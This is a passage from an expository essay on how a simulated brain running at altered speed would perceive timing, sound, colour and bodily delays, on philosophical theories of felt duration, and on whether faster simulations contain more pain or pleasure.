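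The mismatch also changes the relative timing of sight and sound. *Depth Cues and Perceived Audiovisual Synchrony of Biological Motion* reports that sound takes about 3 ms to travel each metre, and that the ear converts sound into neural signals in about 1 ms, while the eye takes about 50 ms to convert light. In a living person, these differences cancel when the source is about 16 metres away. If the simulation includes the delays of the eye and ear, they stay the same in simulated time, but sound takes 30 simulated ms to travel each metre. The differences then cancel at 1.6 metres, and the voice of someone across the room trails their lips by a tenth of a simulated second or more.

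Other timing cues would also go wrong. Buonomano and Rovelli (2021) point out in *Bridging the neuroscience and physics of time* that brains keep time on scales from microseconds to hours. Brains locate a sound partly by how much sooner it reaches one ear than the other, which in people is never more than about 0.7 ms. At $k$ = 10, a difference of 0.7 ms would become 7 simulated ms, longer than any that a human head normally produces. The sun would also rise only once every ten simulated days.

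### Reacting with a slow body

A fast brain can still control a body at least as quickly as a normal one. Suppose the brain needs 100 simulated ms to turn what it sees into a command. At $k$ = 10 this takes 10 ms of wall-clock time, so with the 200 ms limb delay the whole response takes 210 ms instead of 300. At $k$ = 0.1 it takes 1.2 seconds. The slow brain senses its own movements after only 20 simulated ms, which would seem wonderfully prompt, but the mug hits the floor before it can react. (At the fly model's speed, a one-second event would be over in 3.3 simulated ms. Eon's virtual body can wait for the brain to catch up, but a real robot cannot.)

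The fast brain's difficulty is that it has learned to control a quicker body. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*, modelled how an animal repositions a leg after a stumble. Leaving out a constant term for gravity, their feedback controller applies a torque of

$$\tau(t) = K_p\left[\theta_r - \theta(t - t_{SM})\right] - K_d\,\dot{\theta}(t - t_{SM})$$

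Here $\theta_r$ is the target angle, $\theta$ is the leg's angle, $\dot{\theta}$ is its speed and $t_{SM}$ is the delay. The first term pulls the leg towards the target and the second brakes it. Both terms use old information, so if the delay is long, the controller keeps pulling after the leg has reached the target. The controller has to act more gently to stay stable, which makes it slower. For a one-kilogram animal with a 31 ms delay, the fastest feedback correction took 199 ms, but at full sprint the leg swings forward in only 148 ms. A preplanned movement that ignored feedback took 62 ms.

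At $k$ = 10, a brain that measured the limb's speed in simulated time would sense a tenth of the real speed. If it kept its old habits, it would brake a tenth as hard as needed and overshoot. It could relearn how hard to brake, or plan each movement in advance and wait two simulated seconds to see the result.

### Colour and pitch

A steady colour can look the same at any $k$, even though the tone shifts, because neurons don't follow the vibrations of light. Human eyes have three types of cone, each sensitive to a different band of wavelengths, and the brain works out colour from how strongly the types respond relative to one another. A camera's filters sort light in a similar way before any signal reaches the simulation, and the encoder then excites the corresponding simulated cones. The ratio between cone types doesn't involve time, so changing $k$ needn't change it.

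Brightness is harder to preserve. Only a tenth as many photons arrive per simulated second, so the room would look dim if the encoder passed on each photon as it arrived. Multiplying the signal by ten would restore the average brightness, but the picture would be grainier because the random variation in photon counts would be about three times larger relative to the signal.

Pitch depends on how the encoder is built. If it feeds the raw sound wave into a simulated ear, the 440 Hz tone becomes a rumble at 44 Hz, and a man's voice at 110 Hz falls below the range of human hearing. At $k$ = 0.1, frequencies rise tenfold instead, so everything above 2,000 Hz becomes ultrasonic. Because different places along the inner ear respond to different frequencies, the encoder could instead treat pitch more like colour, analysing the sound outside the simulation and exciting the nerve fibres that normally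 respond to 440 Hz. These fibres also tend to fire in time with the wave, so the encoder would have to generate spikes with the right rhythm in simulated time too.

### What the encoder can and cannot repair

The jerky picture is the easiest thing to improve. The encoder can turn six frames per simulated second back into 60 by calculating nine intermediate frames between each real pair. It can't start until the second frame of the pair arrives, so the picture runs at least 167 simulated ms late. Predicting the next frame avoids this delay but gives the wrong picture whenever something suddenly changes direction. Neither method can recover an event that happened between frames. A camera taking 600 frames per second could capture it, but each exposure would collect at most a tenth as much light. At $k$ = 0.1 the encoder has too many frames and must either average them, which blurs movement,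 or throw most of them away.

Pitch-shifting software can multiply every frequency by ten without shortening the sound. To a brain running ten times faster than normal, a voice would then have its usual pitch, but a 200 ms syllable would still last two simulated seconds. The software also adds a delay, because it has to collect sound before it can measure the frequencies. Telling 440 Hz from 450 Hz takes roughly a tenth of a second of sound, which is one simulated second.

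To restore duration as well as pitch, the encoder has to store the input and play it back faster. It could record the room for one second, then play the recording in a tenth of a second of wall-clock time. The brain would see and hear a normal second, but playback would start ten simulated seconds after the events did, and the brain would then spend nine simulated seconds without input before the next recording was ready. That delay would be acceptable for messages but too long for catching a mug. A slow brain would fall behind during continuous playback at natural speed. At $k$ = 0.1, it would have seen only the first six minutes of events after an hour of wall-clock time, and it would keep falling further behind unless the encoder skipped some of the input.

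When the brain runs at $k$ = 10, the room supplies only one second of new events for every ten seconds of brain activity, and no encoder can change that. Designers can instead replace the room with a virtual world that also runs at $k$ = 10, so that sights, sounds and limb movements would have their normal timing relative to the brain. This would require more computing, and the brain would lose direct contact with the real room.

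In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects whole brain emulations of people, which he calls ems, to spend most of their working and leisure time in virtual worlds. They could meet there if signals between their computers took less time than their reactions. For ems running at $k$ = 1,000, he puts the maximum distance between computers at 15 kilometres. Light takes 0.1 ms to travel that far and back, which is 100 simulated ms. By the same calculation, ems at $k$ = 10 could be 1,500 kilometres apart. Hanson also expects ems to change speed temporarily. An em that slowed to $k$ = 1 to talk to someone in the room would need no special encoder, but would lose its speed advantage during the conversation.

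### Matching the body to the brain

An em that has to do physical work can't stay in a virtual world, so Hanson suggests changing its body. He argues that a faster em would find it natural to control a proportionally smaller body. At $k$ = 1,000, which he thinks would be a typical speed, the body would be about a millimetre tall, and at $k$ = 10 about 18 centimetres.

The idea goes back to Hanson's *Lillipution Uploads* (1992), a message to an online nanotechnology group. He assumed that if a body shrinks but its materials stay similar, the periods of its movements shrink in proportion to its size. This follows if the strength of a muscle or motor is proportional to its cross-section. In a body a tenth as tall, force falls by a factor of 100 and mass by a factor of 1,000, so limbs accelerate ten times as fast. They have a tenth as far to go, so each movement takes a tenth of the time. If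 the 200 ms limb delay also shrinks in proportion, to 20 ms, a brain at $k$ = 10 senses its movements after the usual 200 simulated ms.

In the 1992 version, the computer had to fit inside the head. Hanson calculated that a brain needing $10^{15}$ bits of memory would have a body 6.8 millimetres tall that moved 266 times faster than a person's. He also worked out that the processors would give off 56 watts at their rated speed, which he recognised was too much for such a small body.

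Shrinking the body to match a faster brain doesn't fully restore normal experience. Hanson notes that gravity seems weaker and wind stronger to a small, fast em. An 18-centimetre body falls its own height in about a third of the time a full-sized one takes, but a brain at $k$ = 10 would need it to fall in a tenth of the time for the fall to seem normal. The rule also stops working at the highest speeds. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, argues that speed-ups of at least a million seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. A body shrunk by the same factor would be under two micrometres tall, smaller than a red blood cell.

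Living mammals offer a rough check on whether smaller bodies are proportionally quicker. In *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, More and Donelan (2018) combined their own recordings with published data on the fastest leg reflex, which runs through the spinal cord. They found that the delay from the stretching of a muscle to the peak of its response is about $31M^{0.21}$ ms for an animal weighing $M$ kilograms, which gives 10 ms for a shrew and 180 ms for an elephant.

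A body a tenth as tall with the same proportions weighs a thousandth as much, so by this formula its reflexes would be about 4.3 times faster, not ten. Its leg movements in running would be only about 2.6 times faster. To a brain at $k$ = 10 in an 18-centimetre animal body, reflexes would therefore still seem more than twice as slow as usual. But about 70% of the delay that More and Donelan found occurs in the muscles, which an artificial body could replace with motors. Their results show that shrinking a body isn't enough by itself, but they don't rule out building one that follows Hanson's rule.

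### Delaying one sense

Designers could also leave $k$ at 1 and delay one stream of input, so that the simulated brain sees hands clap 200 ms before it hears the clap. Researchers can do nearly the same to people with a screen and a loudspeaker. They then measure the point of subjective simultaneity, the lag between sight and sound at which the two seem to happen together.

In *Audiovisual temporal recalibration occurs independently at two different time scales*, participants saw 235 flashes over about three minutes, each with a tone 200 ms before or after it. They then judged whether the flash and tone were simultaneous in 98 test pairs with various lags. Such exposure shifts the point of subjective simultaneity towards the lag people have just experienced. The long exposure and the most recent pair contribute to this shift independently. *Flow of Time*, a review, reports that the adjustment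 also occurs with speech and carries over to other perceptual tasks, so people are probably not just changing how they answer.

The adjustment to a lag between sound and light can be small. *Cross-modal correspondence between auditory pitch and visual elevation modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration* reports an experiment on how matching a sound's pitch to a light's height affects this adjustment. After exposure to opposite lags, the timing that seemed simultaneous to the 20 participants differed by only 13.5 ms on average. They accepted lags across a range of about 450 ms as simultaneous, so tolerance probably does more than adaptation to hide a modest delay.

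For touch, the shift can go the other way. In *Bayesian Calibration of Simultaneity in Audiovisual Temporal Order Judgments*, Yamamoto, Miyazaki and colleagues (2012) describe two ways the brain may respond to a repeated lag. Someone who keeps seeing a flash before hearing a tone may come to perceive that order as simultaneous, which cancels the lag. The brain may instead learn that one stimulus usually comes first and use this to interpret unclear cases, so that a truly simultaneous pair seems to arrive in the usual order. The team had found this second effect with touch, and they argue that full adaptation to a lag would hide it. A designer who delayed touch couldn't assume that the simulated brain would learn to ignore the delay.

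People also adjust to delays in the effects of their own actions. In *Temporal Recalibration in Vocalization Induced by Adaptation of Delayed Auditory Feedback*, participants spoke repeatedly for three minutes while hearing their voices immediately, 66 ms late or 133 ms late. They then judged whether their voice was simultaneous or delayed at seven lags, and their judgements shifted towards the delay they had been hearing. If a simulated brain adapted similarly and its designers then removed the delay, it would hear its voice sooner than it expected, and the voice might seem to come before it spoke.

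The brain can also take into account which action produced an effect. In *How actions shape perception*, participants learned that left and right key presses each triggered a particular pairing of sight and sound. The paper concludes that learning these connections helps the brain bind sight and sound in time. A simulated brain with one slow robot arm and one fast one might therefore learn a different delay for each.

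These experiments don't show that a brain could adapt to the delays at $k$ = 10. The longest lag tested was 200 ms, a tenth of the limb delay in simulated time. The lag participants had to learn was also constant, whereas the gap between sight and sound in the room would grow by 30 simulated ms for every metre between the brain's body and the source. A brain that had adjusted to the gap for a person standing nearby would therefore misjudge the timing for someone at the door.

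### Timing differences that persist

Some people live with lasting timing mismatches. *Sight and sound out of synch* (Freeman, Ipser and colleagues, 2013) describes PH, a 67-year-old retired pilot who heard people speak before he saw their lips move. He first noticed it while watching television and blamed bad dubbing, but then it happened in conversation. He also heard his own voice before he felt his jaw move. Scans showed two small areas of damage, one in the midbrain and one in the brainstem.

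The researchers showed PH short films of a speaker, with the sound up to 500 ms early or late, in steps of 125 ms. After each film he said whether the voice came before or after the lip movement, and whether he had heard "ba" or "da". The second question tested the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lip movements changes what people hear. For example, people often hear "da" when the sound "ba" is played over a film of someone saying "ga".

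For PH, voices had to lag lip movements by 210 ms to seem simultaneous, which fits his complaint. But the McGurk effect was strongest when voices led by 240 ms. His brain seemed to treat sound as early when judging order and as late when combining it with lip movements. The problem was largely specific to speech. For flashes paired with bursts of noise, his point of subjective simultaneity was 2 ms from true simultaneity, though with a margin of error of 99 ms.

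PH's 210 ms was not significantly outside the range of healthy participants, although his McGurk timing was. Ten of 37 healthy people also reliably perceived simultaneous voices and lips as out of sync. Healthy people who needed the voice to come later to seem simultaneous with the lips tended to need it to come earlier for the strongest McGurk effect (a correlation of −0.47). The same pattern appeared when 24 other people were tested with an illusion in which a sound makes two moving balls seem to bounce off each other instead of passing through (−0.54).

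To explain this, Freeman and colleagues propose that each mechanism in the brain measures timing relative to the average across mechanisms. If damage makes sound late in one of them, the average moves later, and sound seems early in the others. PH's two figures average out at 15 ms from true simultaneity. The team based this explanation on PH's results, but it also correctly predicted the negative correlation in healthy people, a correlation that would be surprising if a single mechanism synchronised the senses. The explanation is still tentative because they could not observe the average directly.

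*Sight and sound persistently out of synch* later found that healthy people's individual offsets are stable between tests in the same session or a week apart. The offsets persist even though these people see and hear synchronised speech every day. If Freeman and colleagues are right, this may be because the errors already balance, leaving no overall error for the brain to correct.

The location of a delay could therefore matter a great deal. If the encoder holds back all sound by 200 ms, every part of the simulated brain receives it late by the same amount, and the brain may partly adapt. But if designers lengthen the delays in one auditory pathway inside the brain, only some mechanisms receive sound late. A simulated brain that worked like PH's could then hear a voice too early because of the delayed signal inside it, and it might never adjust.

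## How perceptual processing sets the felt length of time

Delaying a signal changes when a simulated brain perceives an event. Designers might also change how long the event seems to last, and they could do this at $k$ = 1 by editing only the circuits for perception, thought, action or timekeeping. Philosophers disagree about which of these processes determines felt duration. The predictions below about felt duration assume that computational functionalism is true and that the simulated brain has experience.

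### Judging a duration and feeling it

Mogensen illustrates the difference between judged and felt duration with someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes that it lasted five. Her false belief doesn't shorten the pain or make it feel shorter. A feeling of duration can also persist after the belief is corrected. *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (Merino-Rajme, 2022) describes a commuter who spends an hour on a train absorbed in one very long song. On arrival, the ride feels as if it took twenty minutes. The commuter checks a watch and learns that it took an hour, but it still feels like twenty minutes, much as two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them.

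Experiments also provide evidence that how quickly time seems to pass can vary independently of how long a period seems to last. Mogensen cites 2016 work by the psychologists Sylvie Droit-Volet and John Wearden, and 2017 work by Droit-Volet's team. Participants reported how quickly time seemed to pass, and either estimated the length of a sound or produced a sound to match a target length. For sounds of up to half a minute, the reported speed of time was unrelated to either measure of duration, but they were related for longer periods.

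These reports don't measure feeling alone. Wearden and colleagues argued in 2014 that people often say time flew only because they looked at a clock and found it later than they thought. Estimates of duration also depend on when people learn they will have to make them. *Attention to the Passage of Time* (Phillips, 2012) describes a 1980 experiment in which people watched a beaker of liquid on an electric burner for 270 seconds. For some of them, the liquid began to boil in the last 30 seconds, or the experimenter started asking questions. These interruptions made the period seem shorter to people who knew in advance that they would have to estimate its length, but longer to people who learned this only afterwards.

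People report only departures from their own normal sense of time. Mogensen therefore suggests finding out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and then asking whether its normal value is different in another mind. The theories below give different accounts of what changes.

Judged duration would be the easier of the two to edit. Phillips thinks people estimate seconds from their memory of how much usually happens in one. If designers altered this memory in a simulated brain, the brain's estimates would change but its perception of each event would not. The brain would discover the change when its estimates disagreed with a clock.

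### Events measured against one's own thoughts

People who survive accidents often say that time slowed down. In the 1970s Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti collected many such reports, including one from a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but to the student it felt like five minutes. Among the people they interviewed who had believed they were about to die, 78% said time seemed to pass differently, nearly always more slowly, and 68% said their thoughts sped up.

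In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) defends the mirroring principle, that an experience lasts as long as the event it presents seems to last. This principle faces a problem when a climber falls for one second and says that it felt like ten, since her experience of falling surely doesn't continue for nine seconds after she lands. Phillips replies that people perceive how long an event lasts only in comparison with other events, including their own thoughts, memories and mental images. The climber had far more thoughts than usual during her fall, so the fall seemed long in comparison, although her experience of it lasted only a second.

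Phillips' account also explains why survivors tend to say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. The climber perceives only a mismatch between the speed of her thoughts and the speed of the world, and she can describe it as a slow world or as fast thoughts, depending on which she treats as normal. If she really had perceived the fall as lasting ten seconds, her thoughts should have seemed to run at their ordinary rate.

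The philosopher Valtteri Arstila has a similar theory, but he thinks people notice their mental speed indirectly, through how quickly they can shift attention, react or begin a new action. He also treats accidents as a special case, whereas Phillips wants to explain everyday timing in the same way. Phillips cites an experiment in which people dealt cards for 42 seconds. They estimated the time at 53 seconds when dealing into a single pile, 43 when sorting by colour and 31 when sorting by suit. Phillips argues that the amount of conscious thought is an important measure of duration, and harder sorting presumably leaves less room for thoughts about anything else. But deciding where a card goes is also thinking, and it isn't obvious why it should count for less.

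On this theory, designers would lengthen felt time by speeding up the circuits for thought, memory and imagination while leaving the senses and the world unchanged. If thought ran at double speed, the simulated brain would have twice as many thoughts while a mug fell from a table. It would say that the mug fell slowly, but it wouldn't see the mug in finer detail.

That last prediction fits the best-known experiment on the subject. In 2007 Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman had people drop from a high platform while looking at a display that alternated slightly too fast to read normally. If fear slowed time by letting people see more per second, the display should have become readable during the fall. It didn't, although people later judged that their own fall had lasted much longer than someone else's. The team concluded that the slowing came from memory. Phillips objects that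 this follows only if felt duration depends on how finely people see. The experiment counts against that idea but not against his own, because it didn't measure how fast people were thinking.

Fear also affected judgements in an older experiment, in which people signalled when they thought five seconds had passed. They signalled after 3.37 seconds while moving towards a precipice and after 4.22 seconds while moving away from one. Because they responded while the interval was still running, the effect is less likely to arise entirely in later recollection, though the experiment still measured only judged duration.

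The theory is harder to apply to minds unlike our own. Mogensen points out that there may be no natural unit for an amount of thinking. We can still compare two people, or a simulated brain before and after an edit, but we may have no way to compare a person with a hummingbird.

### Counting perceptual frames

The brain may perceive the world in discrete frames, combining all the signals that arrive within a short window into one percept before starting the next. If each frame feels equally long, a second should feel longer to a brain that fits more frames into it. The naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed this in the 19th century.

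Merino-Rajme (2014) develops the idea further in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*. In her theory, the unit of felt duration is the quantum, a short stretch of experience that forms a whole, like the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. The felt length of a very short event is the share of its quantum that it seems to take up, and the felt length of a long event is the number of quanta counted during it.

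Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that people count only the quanta they notice. After three hours at a good party, a guest may feel that it has just begun, even though nobody seemed to speak unusually fast. The fun drew the guest's attention away from the quanta, so too few were counted. During a boring film, people notice more quanta, and the film seems to drag although the actors talk at a normal speed. Merino-Rajme rejects the explanation that the guest has forgotten most of the party, because the guest would have forgotten just as much of a dull one, which would have felt longer.

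The commuter's song is harder for her to explain, because following music means attending to short, coherent stretches of sound, which one would expect to make quanta easier to notice. In her 2022 paper she suggests that absorption puts the music on a side branch of the listener's mental timeline. Time seems to pass on that branch and not on the main line, so less time seems to have gone by when the two rejoin. She offers this as one of several factors that affect felt time.

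Mogensen doubts that people are aware of their frames. He suggests a version of the theory in which every frame counts, whether or not the person notices it. A sudden rise in the frame rate could still feel like time slowing down, because the person would begin to see details that normally blur together.

Most of the evidence for frames comes from vision. In 2020 Michael Herzog and colleagues reported experiments with a stream of vertical lines that contained small sideways offsets. Two opposite offsets cancelled out in what people saw if they came within 450 ms of each other. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled. The second and third were 160 ms apart, so a window that slid smoothly through time should have combined them as well. The brain seems to have closed one window at about 450 ms and put the third offset in the next. This is good evidence that some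 visual information updates in jumps, but it doesn't show that experience stops between updates, because the brain could hold one percept until the next replaces it.

Other researchers link frames to the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle reported in 2015 that slower alpha rhythms go with poorer temporal resolution. They suggest that two quick flashes are more likely to fall within the same cycle when cycles are longer, and that the brain can't separate flashes within one cycle. In 2020 Giovanna Mioni and colleagues passed a weak alternating current through people's heads to speed up or slow down the rhythm. Participants who had learned a target duration judged whether new stimuli matched it. A faster rhythm made them judge durations as longer, and a slower one as shorter.

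Mioni's experiment is more informative for a designer because it changed the alpha rhythm instead of just observing it. But it measured how long people judged durations to be, and an internal clock that ran at the pace of the alpha rhythm would give the same result even if perception were continuous.

Researchers also disagree on how long a frame is. Herzog's windows last about 450 ms, while an alpha cycle lasts roughly 100 ms. A doorbell's "ding-dong" is longer than either, so evidence for these frames is not direct evidence for Merino-Rajme's quanta. Different stages of perception may well use different windows, but a frame theorist must then say which one sets felt duration. A rhythm in the brain also doesn't have to produce a rhythm in experience, just as an engine with separate piston strokes can move a car smoothly.

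Designers could shorten the frames in a simulated brain by speeding up the rhythm that controls them or by shortening every time constant in the visual circuits. The brain would then see quick movements more sharply. If the frame theory is true, the brain would also feel more time passing.

### Flicker and animal vision

A flickering light looks steady once it flickers faster than a certain rate, called the observer's critical flicker-fusion frequency. Mogensen puts this rate at about 60 Hz for people, 146 Hz for pied flycatchers (small birds), and 200 to 350 Hz for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If these were frame rates, and felt time were proportional to the number of frames, a second would feel about 2.4 times as long to a flycatcher as to a person, and between three and six times as long to these insects.

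The human figure of 60 Hz suggests that flicker fusion rates aren't the frame rates of experience. A light flickering at 60 Hz goes through about six cycles in one alpha cycle and 27 in one of Herzog's windows. Flicker fusion shows how fast the visual system can respond and recover, not how it divides up experience. Lee (2013) points out in a draft paper, *Subjective Duration*, that hearing has much finer temporal resolution than vision, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing.

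Flicker fusion does matter for how often a simulated brain needs input from its sensors. A sampled signal can represent flicker only up to half its sampling rate. Eon's virtual fly gets a reading every 15 ms, so its limit is about 33 Hz. To detect all the flicker that a living fly can, it would need a visual reading at least every 1.4 to 2.5 ms, as well as visual neurons quick enough to use it.

### What there is time to do

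Assassin flies process an image and prepare a response in 6 to 9 ms, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 ms just to begin signalling to the brain. The fly's whole hunt lasts about a quarter of a second, too fast for a person to follow.

The philosopher Simon Prosser connects felt time with possibilities for action. In the simplest version of this idea, a second feels longer to a creature that could do more in it. This version may not do justice to Prosser's account of why time seems to pass more or less quickly, which Phillips calls "sophisticated" in a review of Prosser's book *Experiencing Time*.

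On this view, designers would lengthen felt time by shortening the delays between perceiving and acting and giving the simulated brain a body fast enough to match. The brain would notice that it could now catch the falling mug. Speeding up its thoughts would achieve much less. The brain at $k$ = 10 with an ordinary robot arm has ten times as many thoughts per outside second, but it takes 210 ms to respond instead of 300, so it can make only 1.4 times as many responses, one after another, in the same time. The room should seem ten times slower to this brain if felt time depends on thought, but only slightly slower if it depends on what the arm can do.

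Someone strapped into a dentist's chair can do very little, yet time doesn't seem to pass quickly. A defender of the view might answer that the person's general abilities are what count, or that eye movements and shifts of attention are actions too. Counting shifts of attention as actions makes the view more plausible, but also brings it close to Arstila's.

### Information and internal clocks

In an experiment by Peter Tse and colleagues (2004), people watched a series of black circles, each shown for 1,050 ms, with a red one among them. The red circle seemed to last as long as the black ones when it was shown for only 800 ms. Tse's team suggested that the unexpected circle draws attention, so the brain processes more information while it is visible, and that this stretches subjective time. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman suggested instead that the black circles seem short because the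 brain uses less effort to process something it has just seen. Either way, felt duration seems to increase with the amount of processing.

Lee accepts that processing may influence felt duration, but he denies that felt duration consists in it. He lists several possible meanings of "amount of information": how improbable the scene is, how large the brain's representation of it is, how finely the senses divide space and time, or how many noticeable events it contains. Most of these measures differ between senses, or within one sense from moment to moment. If someone takes off their glasses or closes their eyes, they receive much less visual information, but time doesn't suddenly seem to speed up.

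Lee's main objection is that information affects felt duration only when a timing mechanism uses it as a cue. A creature with rich experiences but no way to track time would get no sense of duration from all that information. Another creature could time events with a dedicated circuit that ignored how much information was coming in. Lee objects to Phillips on the same grounds, arguing that a burst of thoughts makes an event feel longer only if something in the brain uses thoughts to measure time. Phillips could reply that people are directly aware of their thoughts and don't need a separate clock to read them. The objection is more damaging to the information theory, because much of the information the brain processes never becomes conscious.

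Lee also rejects the idea that an experience has an inner length separate from its length on a clock. On his view, the nearest thing is how long the experience seems when the subject looks back on it. So the natural way for a designer to change felt length is to alter the timing mechanism, which psychologists often model as a pacemaker that sends out pulses and a counter that adds them up. In a simulated brain with such a circuit, designers could double the pacemaker's rate and change nothing else. A ten-second wait would then seem like twenty until the brain readjusted, and the brain would report that clocks were running slow. It would not have more thoughts than usual during the wait or see finer detail.

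### When the world seems to run fast or slow

Some patients say events around them look faster or slower. White's *The curious case of the fast feelers* discusses 84 case reports of distorted time that Jan Dirk Blom and colleagues collected in 2021. In 33 of them, things seemed to happen too fast, and in 16, too slowly. One stroke patient saw hospital doctors moving as if in a film played at the wrong speed. A patient with a fractured skull saw people moving extremely fast and felt that he was too.

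White separates these cases from those in which time itself seems to drag or rush. A person who took mescaline, for example, felt time rushing on but overestimated durations threefold. Patients describe either events moving at the wrong speed or time passing strangely, but not both, which White thinks points to two different malfunctions. The reports can't show how common either problem is, but in a 1989 questionnaire study, 1.4% of a large sample of schoolchildren said they had experienced fast motion.

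Seeing events speeded up seems paradoxical, because a person who really perceived the world at double speed would soon be perceiving the future. White proposes that the distortion lies instead in the brain's memory of roughly the last second, in which each item carries a marker showing how long ago it occurred. A timing mechanism updates these markers as time passes. If the mechanism slows to half its normal rate, an event from 400 ms ago carries a marker of 200 ms, and everything that happened over those 400 ms seems to have taken half as long. Other people then appear to have moved at double speed, although the patient's senses work normally and keep up with events.

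In a simulated brain built this way, designers could make the world look slow by updating the markers too quickly. The brain would see people moving at half speed but would gain no extra time to think or respond. It might notice that a movement that looked slow was over before it could react.

White calls this a conjecture. He suggests that rings of neurons firing in sequence might drive the markers, but nobody has found the markers or shown that damage to such a ring produces these symptoms. He also disagrees with Arstila about how people in accidents recognise that their thoughts are fast. Arstila thinks they compare their thoughts with memories of normal thinking, whereas White thinks the markers are enough, because they show more thoughts than usual within a given span.

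Phillips' theory suggests another explanation, that the patients' thoughts had slowed down. The world would then seem fast by comparison, and so would the patient's own body, as it did to the man with the fractured skull. Measuring how quickly such patients think during an episode would help decide between the two explanations.

### Doubling the visual frame rate

The theories disagree most clearly when designers change one part of the brain and leave the rest alone. Suppose a simulated brain at $k$ = 1 sees in frames of 100 ms, and designers shorten these to 50 ms. The encoder delivers input often enough to fill the new frames. Hearing, thought, the body and any timing circuits stay the same. When the brain watches a violinist draw a bow across a string for one second, it now sees the stroke in 20 frames instead of 10.

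| If felt duration depends on | The bow stroke feels like |
|---|---|
| The amount of thought during the event | 1 second |
| What the brain could do in the time | about 1.1 seconds |
| The number of frames, noticed or not | 2 seconds |
| The number of frames the brain notices | 1 to 2 seconds |
| The amount of information processed | 1 to 2 seconds, depending on the measure |
| A separate timing circuit | 1 second |
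| Markers in a record of the recent past | 1 second |

The figure for action assumes that the brain can't respond to anything until the current frame ends. The average wait falls from 50 ms to 25 ms, so a response that took 300 ms now takes 275 ms, and the brain can fit in about 9% more responses. On Arstila's theory, too, the stroke might seem very slightly longer if the brain noticed that it was reacting sooner. The row for noticed frames assumes that Merino-Rajme's quanta are the same as these visual frames, which they may not be. The information measures differ because successive frames of a slow movement are nearly identical, so doubling the number of frames adds much less than double the new information.

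If a timing circuit counted visual frames instead, the brain would judge the stroke to have lasted two seconds until it learned to correct for the change. On Lee's view, the stroke would seem that long in retrospect.

Under every theory, the brain could see more detail, such as a quiver in the bow that used to be a blur, so seeing the quiver would not show that felt time had changed. A better test is to ask whether the stroke itself seemed slow.

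The violin's note is a problem for the two-second prediction. Since hearing hasn't changed, the note should still feel one second long, but the brain sees the stroke begin and end with the note. A frame theorist could say that each frame covers all the senses, but then speeding up vision alone wouldn't produce more frames. Alternatively, each sense could have its own felt time. Lee cites some evidence for this from Pariyadath and Eagleman, who found that an unexpected sound doesn't make a light flickering at the same moment seem to flicker more slowly. But people already hear with finer temporal resolution than they see, and a note doesn't seem to last longer than the bow stroke that makes it. If the simulated brain's sense of time worked like a person's, it would probably see the quiver and still feel that the stroke had lasted about a second.

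## Whether a faster simulation contains more pain and pleasure

Changing the speed of a whole simulation might leave the character of its experience alone and still change how much experience there is. A two-hour headache can hurt in exactly the same way as a one-hour headache, but it is worse because there is more of it. Functionalists expect a headache at $k$ = 1,000 to feel just like one at $k$ = 1. They still have to say how much pain it contains, and that depends on which clock they use. (The arguments below assume that the simulated brain has experience and that functionalists are right about how it feels.)

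### Measuring pain in subjective time

Suppose a simulated brain and its virtual world run at $k$ = 1,000, and the brain has a steady headache for one hour of wall-clock time. The brain goes through 1,000 simulated hours, so it will remember almost six weeks of pain.

| Headache | Wall-clock time | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour at $k$ = 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| One wall-clock hour at $k$ = 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
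| One simulated hour at $k$ = 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour |

If simulated time is the right measure, the six-week headache is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary hour of the same pain, and the 3.6-second headache is as bad as the ordinary hour. If wall-clock time is the right measure, the six-week headache is no worse than the ordinary hour, and the 3.6-second headache is a thousandth as bad.

*Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ask how long a convicted emulation should spend in prison. At $k$ = 1,000, four years of wall-clock time would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four simulated years would take about 35 hours. They also ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's, since the AI suffers for more subjective time during each second of delay.

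Bostrom and Yudkowsky favour subjective time, though they don't argue for it. In their sense, its rate depends on how fast the brain's basic operations run, not on a person's estimate of how long something lasted. A stimulant can make someone's thoughts race, but they doubt that it speeds up those operations very much. For a simulated brain, subjective time in this sense is therefore roughly the same as simulated time.

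Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, define the duration of an experience as wall-clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. If $T$ is the wall-clock time, the duration that counts is

$$D = kT$$

Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively propose that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, while running it twice produces twice as much. Bostrom had earlier applied a similar measure to desires, arguing in *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006) that a desire has more ethical weight the longer it lasts in subjective time.

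If simulated time is the right measure, one brain at $k$ = 1,000 gets as much pleasure from a pleasant wall-clock hour as a thousand people would. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. According to Mogensen, they give speed as one of several reasons to think that such minds could enjoy most of the well-being that will ever exist.

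Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues briefly for the subjective measure. It holds that the value of an experience in itself depends only on what it is like to have it, so two experiences that feel exactly alike are equally good or bad, however long each takes by the clock. The post also addresses the intuition that ten minutes of pain is more pain than five, and therefore worse. It replies that this is true only if everything else is equal, which is not the case when time passes at different subjective rates.

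*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, describes a case that makes the subjective measure more appealing. A player takes off a headset and learns that the decades of life she remembers were an arcade game that lasted a few minutes. If the machine only gave her false memories, she had a few minutes of experience. But if it ran her brain faster, she lived through every friendship and loss, and it is hard to believe that they count for no more than a few minutes of an ordinary game. The thesis also describes a trade that seems worthwhile by the wall-clock measure, in which someone avoids one ordinary second of agony by accepting half a second that takes a million subjective years to live through.

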